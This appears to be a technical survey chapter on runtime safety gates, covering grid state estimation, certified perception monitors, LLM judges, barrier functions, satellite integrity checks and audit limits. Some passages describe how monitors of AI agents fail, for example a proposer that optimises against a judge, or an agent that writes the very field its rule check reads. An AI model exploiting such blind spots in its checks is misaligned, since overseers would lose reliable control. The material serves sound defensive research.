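The estimate moves by *c*, but the residual does not change. A tighter threshold would not help, because these readings pass whenever the original ones would have. Liu, Ning and Reiter drew attention to this in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), where the errors come from an attacker who knows *H* and can alter enough meters.

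Independent faults rarely produce errors that are consistent with each other in this way, so the residual test is useful against a single broken meter. It is weak against a common cause, such as an attacker or a calibration mistake repeated across several instruments. Extra meters help because more of them have to be wrong together, but some combination of errors always remains invisible to the test. The operator can remove the problem by guaranteeing that enough individual meters are correct. If the first two in the example cannot be wrong, an invisible error must be zero on both, which forces *c* to be zero. The assurance then depends on whatever protects those two meters.

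### Evidence that the proposer must supply

Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so a gate can require the proposer to supply evidence that its action is safe. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to driverless cars, where the hardest part to verify is perception, the software that turns raw sensor data into a picture of the road.

The main example is driving in snow. A LiDAR unit, which measures distances with laser beams, picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as obstacles. A simple monitor might intervene when 10% of the points are too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A much lower threshold would stop the car for snow. Separating snow from obstacles takes a more complex algorithm, which would make the monitor hard to verify.

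Certified Control leaves that algorithm in the untrusted controller. To continue ahead, the controller must give the monitor a certificate with the proposed action and a selection of LiDAR points, arranged in rows, with the snow removed. The certificate also includes the height of each row, the edges of a rectangle representing the lane ahead, the stopping distance, and the largest permitted gaps between points. In the full design, the sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot alter or invent them.

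The monitor then tests three things:

- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the points reach across the whole lane rectangle, from side to side and from top to bottom.
- Density: no gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds its limit.

The density test stops a faulty controller from hiding an obstacle. If the controller's filter mistakes a branch for snow and drops the branch's points, this leaves a hole in the pattern and the certificate fails.

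The proof that a pass rules out large obstacles within the stopping distance depends on how the laser beams are spaced. If neighbouring points on a line are at most a distance δ apart, and the first and last are within δ of the ends, then any stretch of the line longer than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would therefore have blocked at least one of the beams in the certificate. That beam would have returned a distance shorter than the stopping distance, and the distance test would have failed.

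Jackson and colleagues proved this fact by hand and checked it with an automated theorem prover for up to 100 points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller and its libraries have 2,162. This result goes further than verifying a checker in the earlier sense, because it connects the code to a claim about physical obstacles. That claim still assumes that the LiDAR readings are correct, the rectangle is in the right place and the car can stop in the stated distance.

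The controller must also be unable to change the limits. The published specification lists the stopping distance and the permitted gaps among the certificate's parameters. A controller that could set the permitted gap to ten metres could get a certificate with hardly any points accepted, so a real monitor would have to store these numbers itself.

The trials used a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti for snow. When the filter worked properly and the road ahead was clear, the monitor accepted the certificate despite the confetti. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate because of the holes this left. The trials were demonstrations that produced no error rates, and the LiDAR points were not yet signed.

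The check can pass with a pole in the lane, because a pole narrower than the permitted gap may not block any of the chosen beams. The certificate contains only shape and size, so the monitor treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate, the monitor stops the car even if the road is empty.

Jackson and colleagues tried a similar certificate for lane markings. The controller presents a camera image and the lines it reports, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong detections but also rejected correct lines that were badly faded. They trust this certificate less than the LiDAR one because a lane line is a social convention. A laser reflection is physical evidence of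 a clear path, whereas a bright stripe in an image may be sunlight on a concrete barrier.

To deal with that case, they added LiDAR points along the claimed lines and checked that these lay on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape raised on a platform, the lines looked plausible in the camera image, but the monitor rejected them. This check compares sensors that work on different principles, which makes a shared error less likely. However, the controller also supplies the position of the ground without evidence, so the check would pass if the controller gave a wrong ground plane that ran through the raised tape.

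Even genuine evidence can be out of date. In a security test with signed camera images, the monitor rejected any image more than 0.8 seconds old. It detected all four kinds of cheating controller the researchers had written, including one that sent old images. But a car at 10 m/s travels 8 m in 0.8 seconds, so the stopping distance has to include those 8 m too.

### What a judge's score is about

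Some questions are hard to reduce to a formula, such as whether a robot has tidied a room well or whether an email contains private data. Gates for such questions rely on judges, and Wan, Yue and colleagues compare the options by availability and credibility. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a high score.

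Human judges can say most directly what a task was meant to achieve, but they are slow and expensive. Rules are easy to apply and can support formal guarantees if the state estimate and the rules' assumptions are correct. Learned models can score almost anything at any moment, but the accuracy of their scores depends on how well their training carries over to the case at hand. The easiest scores to obtain come from the robot's own policy, such as its uncertainty about its next action. These scores describe the model more than the world, and a failure that looks familiar to the policy can receive a high score.

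Across the four families, the survey finds that more readily available checkers are less credible, a pattern it calls "no free checker". This is an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement on a common scale. It is still a problem for a gate, which needs a verdict before every action and so tends to rely on the less credible checkers.

A score for task success does not measure safety. In the survey's benchmarks that test the two separately, robots that complete more tasks are not safer. A judge's accuracy can also depend on the kind of input. In one case reported in Wan and colleagues' survey, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between video from a simulator based on a learned model and recordings of real robots doing the same tasks.

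In simulation, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with the true state. In one of Liu and colleagues' trials, all eight steps of a plan to move tomato sauce passed their checks, but the simulator's test of the finished task failed because the robot had moved a bottle of something else. The opposite mistake also occurred. In 56 of 260 successful trials, the simulator's test showed that the task was complete after a step that the auditing model had not recommended keeping.

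A judge that is accurate on average can still make a poor gate, because a proposer that searches for high-scoring actions, or learns from which ones pass, will tend to find the rare cases the judge gets wrong. The survey therefore sets a higher standard for a runtime gate than for a judge that only ranks finished work. It also notes that all the agreement rates it collected came from candidates that nobody had selected for their ability to fool the judge.

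### Rules that look mechanical

Someone has to decide which rules need a judge. A few lines of code can check the rule "Keep logs for 24 months", but code can't determine whether "the disclosure is adequate". A single rule may contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment.

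An agent that works under thousands of externally written rules might use a language model to sort conditions that a fixed procedure can check from those that need judgment. Rhodes (2026) tested whether this works in *Not Self-Decidable*, using four models from three companies to classify 832 conditions, each drawn from a rule or an instruction. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

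On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o called 41 of them checkable and Llama-3.1-70B called 145. The order reversed on 73 rules for a working credit agent, where GPT-4o called 62 checkable and Llama 48, so neither model could be relied on as the cautious one. GPT-4o wrongly called 71% of the agent rules that needed judgment checkable, compared with 1% for regulatory text. A newer reasoning model did worse, at 92% on the agent rules. The agent-rule percentages rest on only 24 rules, but all four original models made this error more often on agent rules than on regulatory text.

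Rhodes suggests that the agent rules look mechanical because they mention database fields. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent writes it, so a check of the field would pass whenever the agent had recorded consent, whether or not the customer had given it.

Rhodes built a procedure that writes a program for each rule and accepts it only if it passes several tests. The program must read fields the agent cannot write, and its verdict must change when those fields change but stay the same when the record is reworded. On the agent rules, the procedure accepted 20 conditions and was wrong about three. Accepting every condition that all four models classified as checkable gave 41 conditions with seven mistakes. The procedure made fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer conditions;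 the error rates were similar, at 15% and 17%.

### Whether several verifiers are better than one

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe actions, and a gate allows an action only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of unsafe actions get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% still get past, and the second judge uses resources without catching any more unsafe actions.

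*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the range between these extremes in a simulation. It took 512 items with yes-or-no answers and generated five verdicts for each, with a set probability that each verdict was wrong. When that probability was 35% and errors were independent, a majority vote raised accuracy from 66% to 77% (averaged over the "yes" and "no" items). This is close to the theoretical result, since three or more of five such verdicts are wrong about 23.5% of the time. When the probability was 65%, voting lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%.

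The gain from voting shrank from 11 percentage points to zero as the errors became increasingly shared, with the error rate held at a moderate level.

Agreement among the verdicts was also misleading. With independent errors at a 35% rate, at least four of the five verdicts agreed on only 49% of items, but were right on 90% of those. With fully shared errors, the verdicts agreed on every item and were right on 66%. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the worse panel more. The grid's residual has the same problem, because it is smallest when the meters' errors are consistent with each other.

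A smaller test with real verifiers showed an effect in the same direction. Five calls reached 80% accuracy when the verifiers' errors overlapped little and 72% when the verifiers shared a source of error.

Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. Rhodes's panel had models from three companies. When they all labeled a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text, where their biases differed, but 83% of the time on the agent rules, where their biases ran in the same direction. Rhodes also had one model extract the same facts from a record five times, but the consistency of its answers did not distinguish the rules that needed judgment from those that did not.

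Hu and colleagues propose choosing each additional verifier by how much it reveals about the right answer beyond the existing verdicts, which they estimate from past cases with known outcomes. A second verifier that is less accurate than the first can still be worth adding if it catches different mistakes. In their comparison under a fixed budget of calls, this method reached 65% accuracy with an average of 3.4 calls per item, against 64% with five calls on every item.

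### Removing the property and watching the score

You can easily test whether a check responds to the property it is supposed to detect by removing every trace of that property from the input and seeing whether the score changes. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, did this to a gate on their platform for automatically improving AI agents and found that the gate had stopped measuring one of the two things it was built to measure.

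The platform collects examples of an agent's work and uses them to train a model. Before training, a language model judge scores the collection's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform rejects collections that score too low. The judge is instructed to reward a wide range of starting tasks and to penalise imbalance, where a few tasks supply most of the examples. Its input includes a numerical measure of the imbalance. The platform's developers had assumed that this check worked because it had always returned a score.

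Wang and Qi tested it in 172 settings, with ten runs in each. They varied the judge (three models), the wording of the instructions (four versions), the number of starting tasks (3 to 12), the imbalance (four levels) and the agent (two configurations). In the version with the signal deleted, the prompt did not mention imbalance.

With the deployed judge and instructions and three starting tasks, the score was 0.250 in all 40 runs. It did not change as the share of examples from the most common task rose from 33% to 83%, or when the researchers deleted the signal. Because the score was constant, no fixed threshold could have made the gate respond to imbalance in this setting.

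The failure occurred in only some of the 172 settings. The tests covered 37 configurations, not counting differences in imbalance level, and in nine of these the score was identical at all four levels. All nine used the deployed judge, the smallest of the three models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations. Better evidence against that model comes from a comparison on identical inputs, where its score stayed flat while the scores of both larger models changed with the imbalance. The deployed judge did work in some conditions. With six starting tasks, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. For an agent with six tools, it worked with three starting tasks but failed with four, five and eight. A developer who tested only a working configuration would have concluded that the gate was sound.

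A more explicit instruction largely fixed the problem. Wang and Qi told the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, and it did so in all 16 settings where this happened. But the gate doesn't need a language model to apply this rule, because a single line of ordinary code can compare the stated share with one half.

The deletion test can show that a check does not respond to a property, but passing the test does not show that the check is right, because the score may change for the wrong reason or by too little. The result also depends on which property is removed. The grid's residual changes when one meter breaks, so it would pass a test for single faults, but it would fail a test for errors of the form *Hc*, which leave the residual unchanged.

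Wang and Qi needed 40 calls to the judge for this test, and they recommend repeating it whenever the model, the instructions or the request format changes. Some of those changes are easy to miss. When they checked the settings their gates relied on, they found that their company's gateway had been removing the required output format from requests without reporting an error.

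## Acting when several true states fit the same observations

Even when a check responds to the right property and every sensor works as specified, a reading usually fits more than one true state. If the vehicle's sensor reads 18 m and can be wrong by up to 3 m either way, the obstacle may be anywhere from 15 m to 21 m away. A pass then shows that the approved action is safe only if the action would be safe at every distance in that range.

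### The states that remain possible

Wan and colleagues, whose theorem on runtime assurance adds up the risks over a run, define two sets for this purpose. *C* is the set of states that the observations cannot exclude. *A*(*x*) is the set of actions that are safe in state *x*, meaning that they keep to the safety rule and leave the fallback able to work. The gate may approve only actions that are safe in every state in *C*:

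*A*common(*C*) = ⋂ *A*(*x*), taken over all *x* in *C*.

In the vehicle example, a reading of *r* metres means the true distance could be anywhere from *r* − 3 to *r* + 3 metres. Continuing at 10 m/s is safe if the true distance is at least 15 m. The gate can therefore approve only if the shortest possible distance, *r* − 3, is at least 15 m, which gives the cut-off of *r* ≥ 18.

Earlier readings can make the set smaller. Suppose the sensor read 22 m a tenth of a second ago, and the vehicle has since moved 1 m towards a stationary obstacle. The old reading puts the obstacle between 18 m and 24 m from the vehicle now. A new reading of 17 m allows 14 m to 20 m by itself, but the two together leave only 18 m to 20 m. The gate still uses the 15 m threshold but now applies it to the lower end of the set, so it can approve even though 17 m is below the 18 m that a single reading would need.

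If the old reading had been 26 m, the two ranges would not overlap, so at least one assumption would have to be false: the 3 m bound, the speed, or the stationary obstacle.

Removing states from *C* can add actions to the approved set but never takes any away. Better sensing therefore lets the system be less cautious without making it less safe, as long as *C* still contains the true state. Wan and colleagues warn against the common mistake of combining separate 95% intervals and treating the result as a 95% region. With 13 quantities and independent errors, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. If the errors are also normally distributed, an engineer would have to widen each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations to get 95% for the whole set.

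### Barrier functions with an allowance for error

A single stopping distance suits a vehicle that either drives on or brakes. For a robot that steers between obstacles, control engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. The robot's commands must satisfy the barrier inequality

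*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*c h*(*x*),

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes in state *x* under command *u*, and *c* is a positive constant. (The general version replaces *c h* with any increasing function that is zero at zero.) The safety margin *h* may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the inequality stays there. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies it.

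Suppose a slow robot can change speed instantly and has an obstacle straight ahead. Moving at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so *ḣ* = −*v*. With *c* = 1 per second, the inequality becomes *v* ≤ *h*. The robot may travel at up to 2 m/s when it has 2 m to spare and up to 0.5 m/s when it has 0.5 m, and it must stop when *h* reaches zero.

The robot has only an estimate *ĥ*. If the estimate can be 0.3 m too large, a robot that follows *v* ≤ *ĥ* may end up 0.3 m inside the required clearance. The rule *v* ≤ *ĥ* − 0.3 prevents this, for the same reason that the vehicle's cut-off had to move from 15 m to 18 m.

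Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, a preprint, give a general form of the extra term. Let *y* be the size of the effect that a unit change in the command has on *ḣ*. The command must then satisfy

*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) + *c h*(*x̂*) ≥ *γ*₁*y* + *γ*₂*y*²,

where *x̂* is the estimated state, *y* is computed there, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are positive constants that the engineers choose.

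To see why this helps, suppose the estimate is wrong by at most *e*, and the controller's command changes by at most *L* for each unit of error in the state. The controller then issues a command that differs by at most *Le* from the one it would have issued with the true state, which changes *ḣ* by at most *Ley*. If *γ*₁ ≥ *Le*, the term *γ*₁*y* covers the whole error and the robot stays in the original safe region. If the error is larger, the second term limits the damage. Completing the square gives

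*γ*₁*y* + *γ*₂*y*² − *Ley* ≥ −(*Le* − *γ*₁)² / 4*γ*₂

for every value of *y*, so *h* can fall below zero, but no further than (*Le* − *γ*₁)² / 4*γ*₂*c*.

In the slow robot's case, *y*, *L* and *c* are all 1. With *γ*₁ = 0.3 and *γ*₂ = 0.1, the rule is *v* ≤ *ĥ* − 0.4. If the estimate is 0.5 m too large, the robot stops 0.1 m inside the required clearance, as the formula predicts (0.2² / 0.4 = 0.1). The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees that the robot never gets more than 0.1 m inside the required clearance, rather than that it never gets inside it at all.

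Engineers can build this controller without a bound on the estimation error, but they need a bound to determine which of the two guarantees holds. Choosing very large constants may reduce the error the robot can tolerate, because they make the command react strongly to small changes in the estimate, which increases *L*.

An older method, the measurement-robust barrier function, takes a known error bound and subtracts the most that each part of the barrier inequality could change within it. This protects the original safe region if some command satisfies the stricter inequality, but often none does. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, shows that the method can rule out every command even when a safe one exists. In its example, the state is a number between 0.95 and 1.05. No command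 satisfies the older method's condition, but *u* = 2 satisfies the original barrier inequality at every state in that range.

Treating the parts of the inequality separately causes this kind of failure. At 1.05 the system is slightly outside the safe region and does not drift back by itself, but the command pushes it back. At 0.95 the command pushes the wrong way, but the system's own drift towards safety and its remaining margin outweigh the push. A calculation that combines the lack of drift and margin at 1.05 with the command's harmful effect at 0.95 guards against a state that does not exist. Tan and colleagues keep the parts together and enforce the inequality over the whole set of possible states.

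### Robots with drifting position estimates

Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, tested these ideas outdoors on a tracked robot that drove around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The reference path it was given would have taken it out of the safe region. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the likely error in that estimate varied during the run. Fifty times a second, the new filter sampled states within the current error bound, computed how much the command would vary among them, and chose *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ accordingly.

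| Filter | Result | Deviation from the reference path |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier, adjusts speed only | Stuck at the first obstacle | 34.2 s |
| Barrier that can also steer, no extra term | Fell off the platform after 24 s | 26.0 s |
| Extra term that depends on the margin | Left the safe region | 26.3 s |
| Extra term with fixed constants | Safe but slow | 35.8 s |
| Extra term that adapts to the current error | Safe | 16.6 s |

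The ordinary barrier got stuck because it could not use the steering, so comparing the second row with the last two is a better way to judge the effect of state uncertainty. The third filter was safe in simulation, where the error bound stayed constant, but unsafe on the platform, where the filter's constants did not adjust to the changing error.

The paper gives one result per filter, so we cannot work out failure rates. The guarantee also does not strictly cover the robot that stayed safe. The theorem assumes the error never exceeds the bound, but the robot used a 95% confidence interval. A finite sample of states may also miss the worst one.

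In the preprint *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) used a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 cm and recorded the true position with a motion-capture system. The robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary barrier and in none of ten with their new filter, which includes an extra term from a neural network.

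Those numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If the two filters were equally good, the ordinary one would still have all three collisions about one time in ten. The recorded paths are more persuasive because they show how the errors caused the collisions. In one run, the estimate put the robot on the wrong side of the first obstacle, so the filter corrected its path too little.

Rober and colleagues also simulated 1,000 flights of a small drone for each filter. At the lower of the two error levels they report, the drone collided in 0.1% of flights with the ordinary barrier and in none with the robust filters. At three times that error, it collided in 17.7% of flights with the ordinary barrier, 15.7% with the adaptive filter of Daş and colleagues, and none with the neural-network filter. The adaptive filter's result is consistent with the theory, because past a certain error it keeps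 the drone only within an enlarged region that may overlap the obstacle. The neural-network filter has no formal guarantee, and its designers set its error bound to cover the errors in the test.

Tan and colleagues' method also avoided every collision, but 2% of its flights ran out of time at the higher error level, and it took 45 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.6 for the neural-network filter. An obstacle directly ahead is difficult for any filter that must use one command for all possible states. The robot should pass on the left if it is slightly left of centre and on the right if it is slightly right. When the estimate allows both positions, slowing down may be the only command that is safe for both.

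### Satellite navigation

For decades, aviation has used a check that never observes the error it guards against. An aircraft's satellite receiver can't measure its own position error because it doesn't know the true position. Instead, it computes a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small probability. It then compares this with an alert limit, which is fixed for each type of operation. If the protection level is larger, the receiver warns the crew that they cannot rely on it for that operation.

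The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the limits in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. They include:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km | None | 5 minutes | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
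| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit and the crew get no warning within the time to alert, so capping it limits false approvals.

On approaches with vertical guidance, many receivers use corrections from a network of ground stations, such as WAAS in the United States or EGNOS in Europe. The network also sends data that the receiver uses to compute *σ*, the standard deviation of a normal distribution meant to cover its vertical error. The vertical protection level is 5.33*σ*, because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million cases. The horizontal multiplier is 6.0, which corresponds to about two in a billion. Almost all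 of the permitted risk is therefore allotted to vertical error, because satellite positioning is less accurate for height than for horizontal position.

If *σ* is 4 m, the protection level is 21 m and the receiver can support an approach with a 35 m limit. If *σ* is 7 m, the protection level is 37 m and the receiver cannot support the approach. This would be a false block if the actual error at that moment were only 1 m. If the actual error were 40 m while the protection level was 21 m, the result would be a false approval, which the receiver could not detect. Engineers can look for such cases on the ground by placing receivers at surveyed points and comparing the protection level with the true error.

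Those comparisons cannot directly confirm a risk of one in ten million. If a station produced an independent error every five minutes, it would take about 95 years to collect ten million. The claim depends on an argument that the normal distribution, with a large enough *σ*, also covers the rare large errors.

A satellite navigation receiver without ground corrections can check its satellites against one another using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Like the operator of a power grid, it has more measurements than unknowns, so it can test the residual, which is the mismatch between the measurements and the values its estimate predicts. Some combinations of errors leave the residual unchanged, so the basic form of RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time.

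In the three-meter grid, this assumption limits the error in the estimate. With a threshold of 1 and otherwise perfect meters, a single faulty meter can be wrong by at most √3, or about 1.7, before the residual exceeds the threshold. That error shifts the estimate of the first angle by no more than 1.2. If two meters can be wrong, the shift has no limit. A RAIM protection level uses the same reasoning, with an allowance for noise. It is the largest position error that one faulty satellite could cause while still passing the test.

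Advanced RAIM, a newer design, replaces the single-fault rule with probabilities. Designers commonly assume a 10⁻⁵ chance that a given satellite is faulty at a given moment. With ten satellites in view, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times 10⁻⁷, so the receiver must protect against it. There are 45 possible pairs, so the chance of two independent faults is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is small enough to accept. But a mistake by the operator of a satellite system could affect many satellites at once, so designers give such faults a separate probability and compare satellites from different systems. These probabilities don't cover an attacker who transmits a consistent set of false signals, which can pass the residual test however large the error is.

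### A limit on every gate

Margins and protection levels reduce false approvals but increase false blocks. Wan and colleagues prove in a preprint that the observations limit how far any gate can reduce both kinds of error.

Suppose a vehicle is creeping forward when its planner proposes to speed up to 10 m/s, which requires 15 m of clear road. (To keep the example simple, ignore the distance it covers while accelerating.) The obstacle is either 16 m away, where the proposal is safe, or 14 m away, where it is not. Let

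- *α* be the false-approval risk, the probability that the gate approves when the distance is 14 m;
- *β* be the false-block rate, the probability that it refuses when the distance is 16 m;
- *δ* be the statistical distinguishability of the two states, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the observations.

Statisticians call *δ* the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two states produce every reading equally often and 1 if the readings always reveal which state is the true one. The theorem is

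*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

In the proof, the gate approves with probability *α* in the unsafe state and 1 − *β* in the safe one. Approval depends only on the observations, so by the definition of *δ* these probabilities differ by at most *δ*. Hence 1 − *β* ≤ *α* + *δ*, which rearranges to the result. The proof does not depend on how the gate decides, so the limit applies to a formula, a language model and a panel of judges. It also covers gates that make random choices, if we count the random numbers among the observations.

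Suppose the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m. A reading above 15 m best separates the two states, since it occurs 69% of the time when the obstacle is 16 m away and 31% of the time when it is 14 m away. The difference, *δ*, is about 0.38. A gate with a false-approval risk of 1% can therefore approve the safe case at most 1% + 38% = 39% of the time.

The gate must do much worse than the 39% bound allows. To approve only 1% of the time when the obstacle is 14 m away, it needs a cut-off of about 18.7 m, and only 9% of readings exceed that when the obstacle is 16 m away. The 39% bound holds for noise of any shape. For normal noise, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, a companion preprint by Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), uses the exact maximum approval rate, Φ(*m* − *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *m* is the separation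 of the two states in standard deviations (1 in this example), and *z* is 2.33 for a risk of 1%.

Averaging 16 independent readings reduces the standard deviation from 2 m to 0.5 m and raises *δ* to about 0.95. With *m* = 4, a gate that keeps its false-approval risk at 1% can approve the safe case 95% of the time. But a sensor that produces 20 readings a second needs about 0.8 seconds to take all 16, so the calculation must allow for how far the vehicle moves in that time.

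Averaging more readings doesn't help if they all share the same error. Suppose the sensor may be mounted so that it always reads 2 m too long. A badly mounted sensor 14 m from the obstacle gives the same readings, with the same probabilities, as a correctly mounted one 16 m away. Then *δ* is 0 however many readings the gate averages, and a gate with a false-approval risk of at most 1% must refuse the safe case at least 99% of the time.

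Language-model judges can have the same problem. An email saying "Maria is back on Monday" may reveal that a colleague has been ill, or only that she has been on holiday. If the judge is given only the email's text, it cannot tell the two cases apart, so a gate that stops 99% of such messages when they are private will also stop 99% of them when they are harmless. A more capable model would not help unless it also had information that separates the cases, such as Maria's calendar.

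### Acting without resolving the ambiguity

The theorem rules out determining at run time which state is the true one when several fit the same observations, but it does not rule out safe operation. Wan and colleagues describe three other approaches.

Engineers can exclude the dangerous state at design time. If a fence keeps everything out of the first 15 m, the obstacle cannot be 14 m away, so the gate no longer has to distinguish that state from a safe one. The certificate's residual probability of failure must then include the chance that someone leaves the fence open.

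Test data alone can't always justify such an exclusion. In the preprint *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues consider a planned sequence of commands for a robot with a simulator and a few real-world measurements. If the plan takes the robot into unmeasured conditions, two different robots could match all the data and still behave differently there. A certifier that has to be right about both must either refuse the plan or predict a range of outcomes too wide to be useful. It can avoid this by assuming a limit on how quickly the simulator's error changes from one condition to another.

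As a simplified example, suppose the simulator predicts braking of 5 m/s² at every speed. A test at 10 m/s also gives 5 m/s², accurate to within 0.1, and the engineers assume that the true figure changes by at most 0.05 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 20 m/s, the braking could then be as low as 5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 4.4 m/s². Stopping at that rate would take about 45 m instead of 40 m.

More tests can disprove the assumption. Measurements at 10 m/s and 12 m/s should differ by at most 0.3 m/s², with 0.1 from the change in speed and 0.2 from measurement error. If the brakes measured 4.5 m/s² at 12 m/s, the difference would be 0.5 m/s², and the assumption or the stated accuracy would be wrong. But tests that agree with the assumption do not establish it at untested speeds, so engineers have to get the limit from elsewhere, such as the physics of the brakes.

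A second alternative is to choose an action that is safe in both states. At 9 m/s the vehicle needs 8.1 + 4.5 = 12.6 m to stop, so the gate can approve that speed whether the obstacle is 14 m or 16 m away. The email assistant could save the message about Maria as a draft. The system gives up some performance but doesn't need to determine which state is the true one.

If no proposed action is safe in every possible state, the gate switches to the fallback, which in this example means the vehicle keeps creeping or stops.

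One objection is that a system could accept a small, stated risk, as satellite navigation does. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their three alternatives are complete only if the gate treats every remaining state as a hard constraint. The objection is sound because normally distributed noise never completely rules out any distance, so even a gate that follows this strict rule has left some improbable states out of *C*.

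The false-approval rate depends on which decisions are counted. With a cut-off of 15 m, the vehicle's gate wrongly approves 31% of the time when the obstacle is 14 m away. If the obstacle is at that distance in only one decision in a thousand, the gate makes a false approval about once in 3,200 decisions, which might be acceptable if the obstacle is a traffic cone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which considers each state separately. But the lower rate depends on the dangerous state being rare, and a move to a busier site or an attacker who creates that state on purpose would raise it towards 31%.

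### Choosing what to measure

Since the limit depends on the observations, engineers can loosen it by measuring something else. In the companion preprint, Wan and colleagues ask which measurements let a gate approve the most actions. They find that the measurements that best distinguish two states can be useless for this purpose.

Suppose it is safe to speed up only if the road is clear for long enough and the tyres grip well enough. With enough readings, a distance sensor alone can distinguish a long clear road with good grip from a short one with poor grip, to any desired certainty. But it cannot tell whether a long clear road has good or poor grip, so the gate still cannot approve speeding up.

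The preprint gives a numerical example in which safety depends on 0.87*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and each unknown has its own instrument. This sum is most certain when 63% of the readings measure *x*₁ and 37% measure *x*₂. Using every reading on *x*₁ would be the quickest way to distinguish two states that differ in the direction of these weights, because *x*₁ has the larger weight. But it would leave *x*₂ completely unknown, so the gate could never approve an action that depends on the sum. When several safety limits apply at once, the best plan gives more weight to measurements relevant to the limits with the smallest margins. The mathematics assumes that readings depend linearly on the state and have normally distributed noise, so it is a guide for systems that stay close to a known operating point.

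### Audits before deployment

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to release a system. *Post-Audit Mirage*, a workshop paper by Behera and Payal (2026), considers an auditor who must use stored test results to judge an update to an AI agent, such as a new rule for who may access a service. The rule may stay safe after release, or it may harm a small group when the mix of users later changes. If both cases produce the same test results, the auditor cannot tell them apart.

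Suppose the auditor releases the update with probability *p*, holds it back with probability *q*, and declines to decide with probability *r*. The evidence is the same in both worlds, so these probabilities must be too. Releasing the update is an error in the harmful world, and holding it back is an error in the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger error rate is at least (1 − *r*)/2. An auditor who declines 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in at least one of the worlds. Behera and Payal present this as an application of standard statistics, and it corresponds to the case *δ* = 0 in the limit for gates.

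They also built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each with 50 rounds of updates. The audit records within each pair matched exactly in all 13,600 rounds, and each of nine decision rules made the same decisions in both deployments. The researchers built the pairs to guarantee this result. It confirms that no information about the true state leaked into the records, but it doesn't show how often real audits face such pairs.

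New data can distinguish the two worlds. Behera and Payal's monitor collects outcomes after the developers have finalized the update, and computes upper and lower bounds on the rate of harm in each group of users. It approves the update if every upper bound is at or below the limit, holds it back if any lower bound is above it, and otherwise makes no decision. With 20,000 attempted observations per deployment, the monitor decided correctly in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs, the study's standard, for each world in all 272 pairs.

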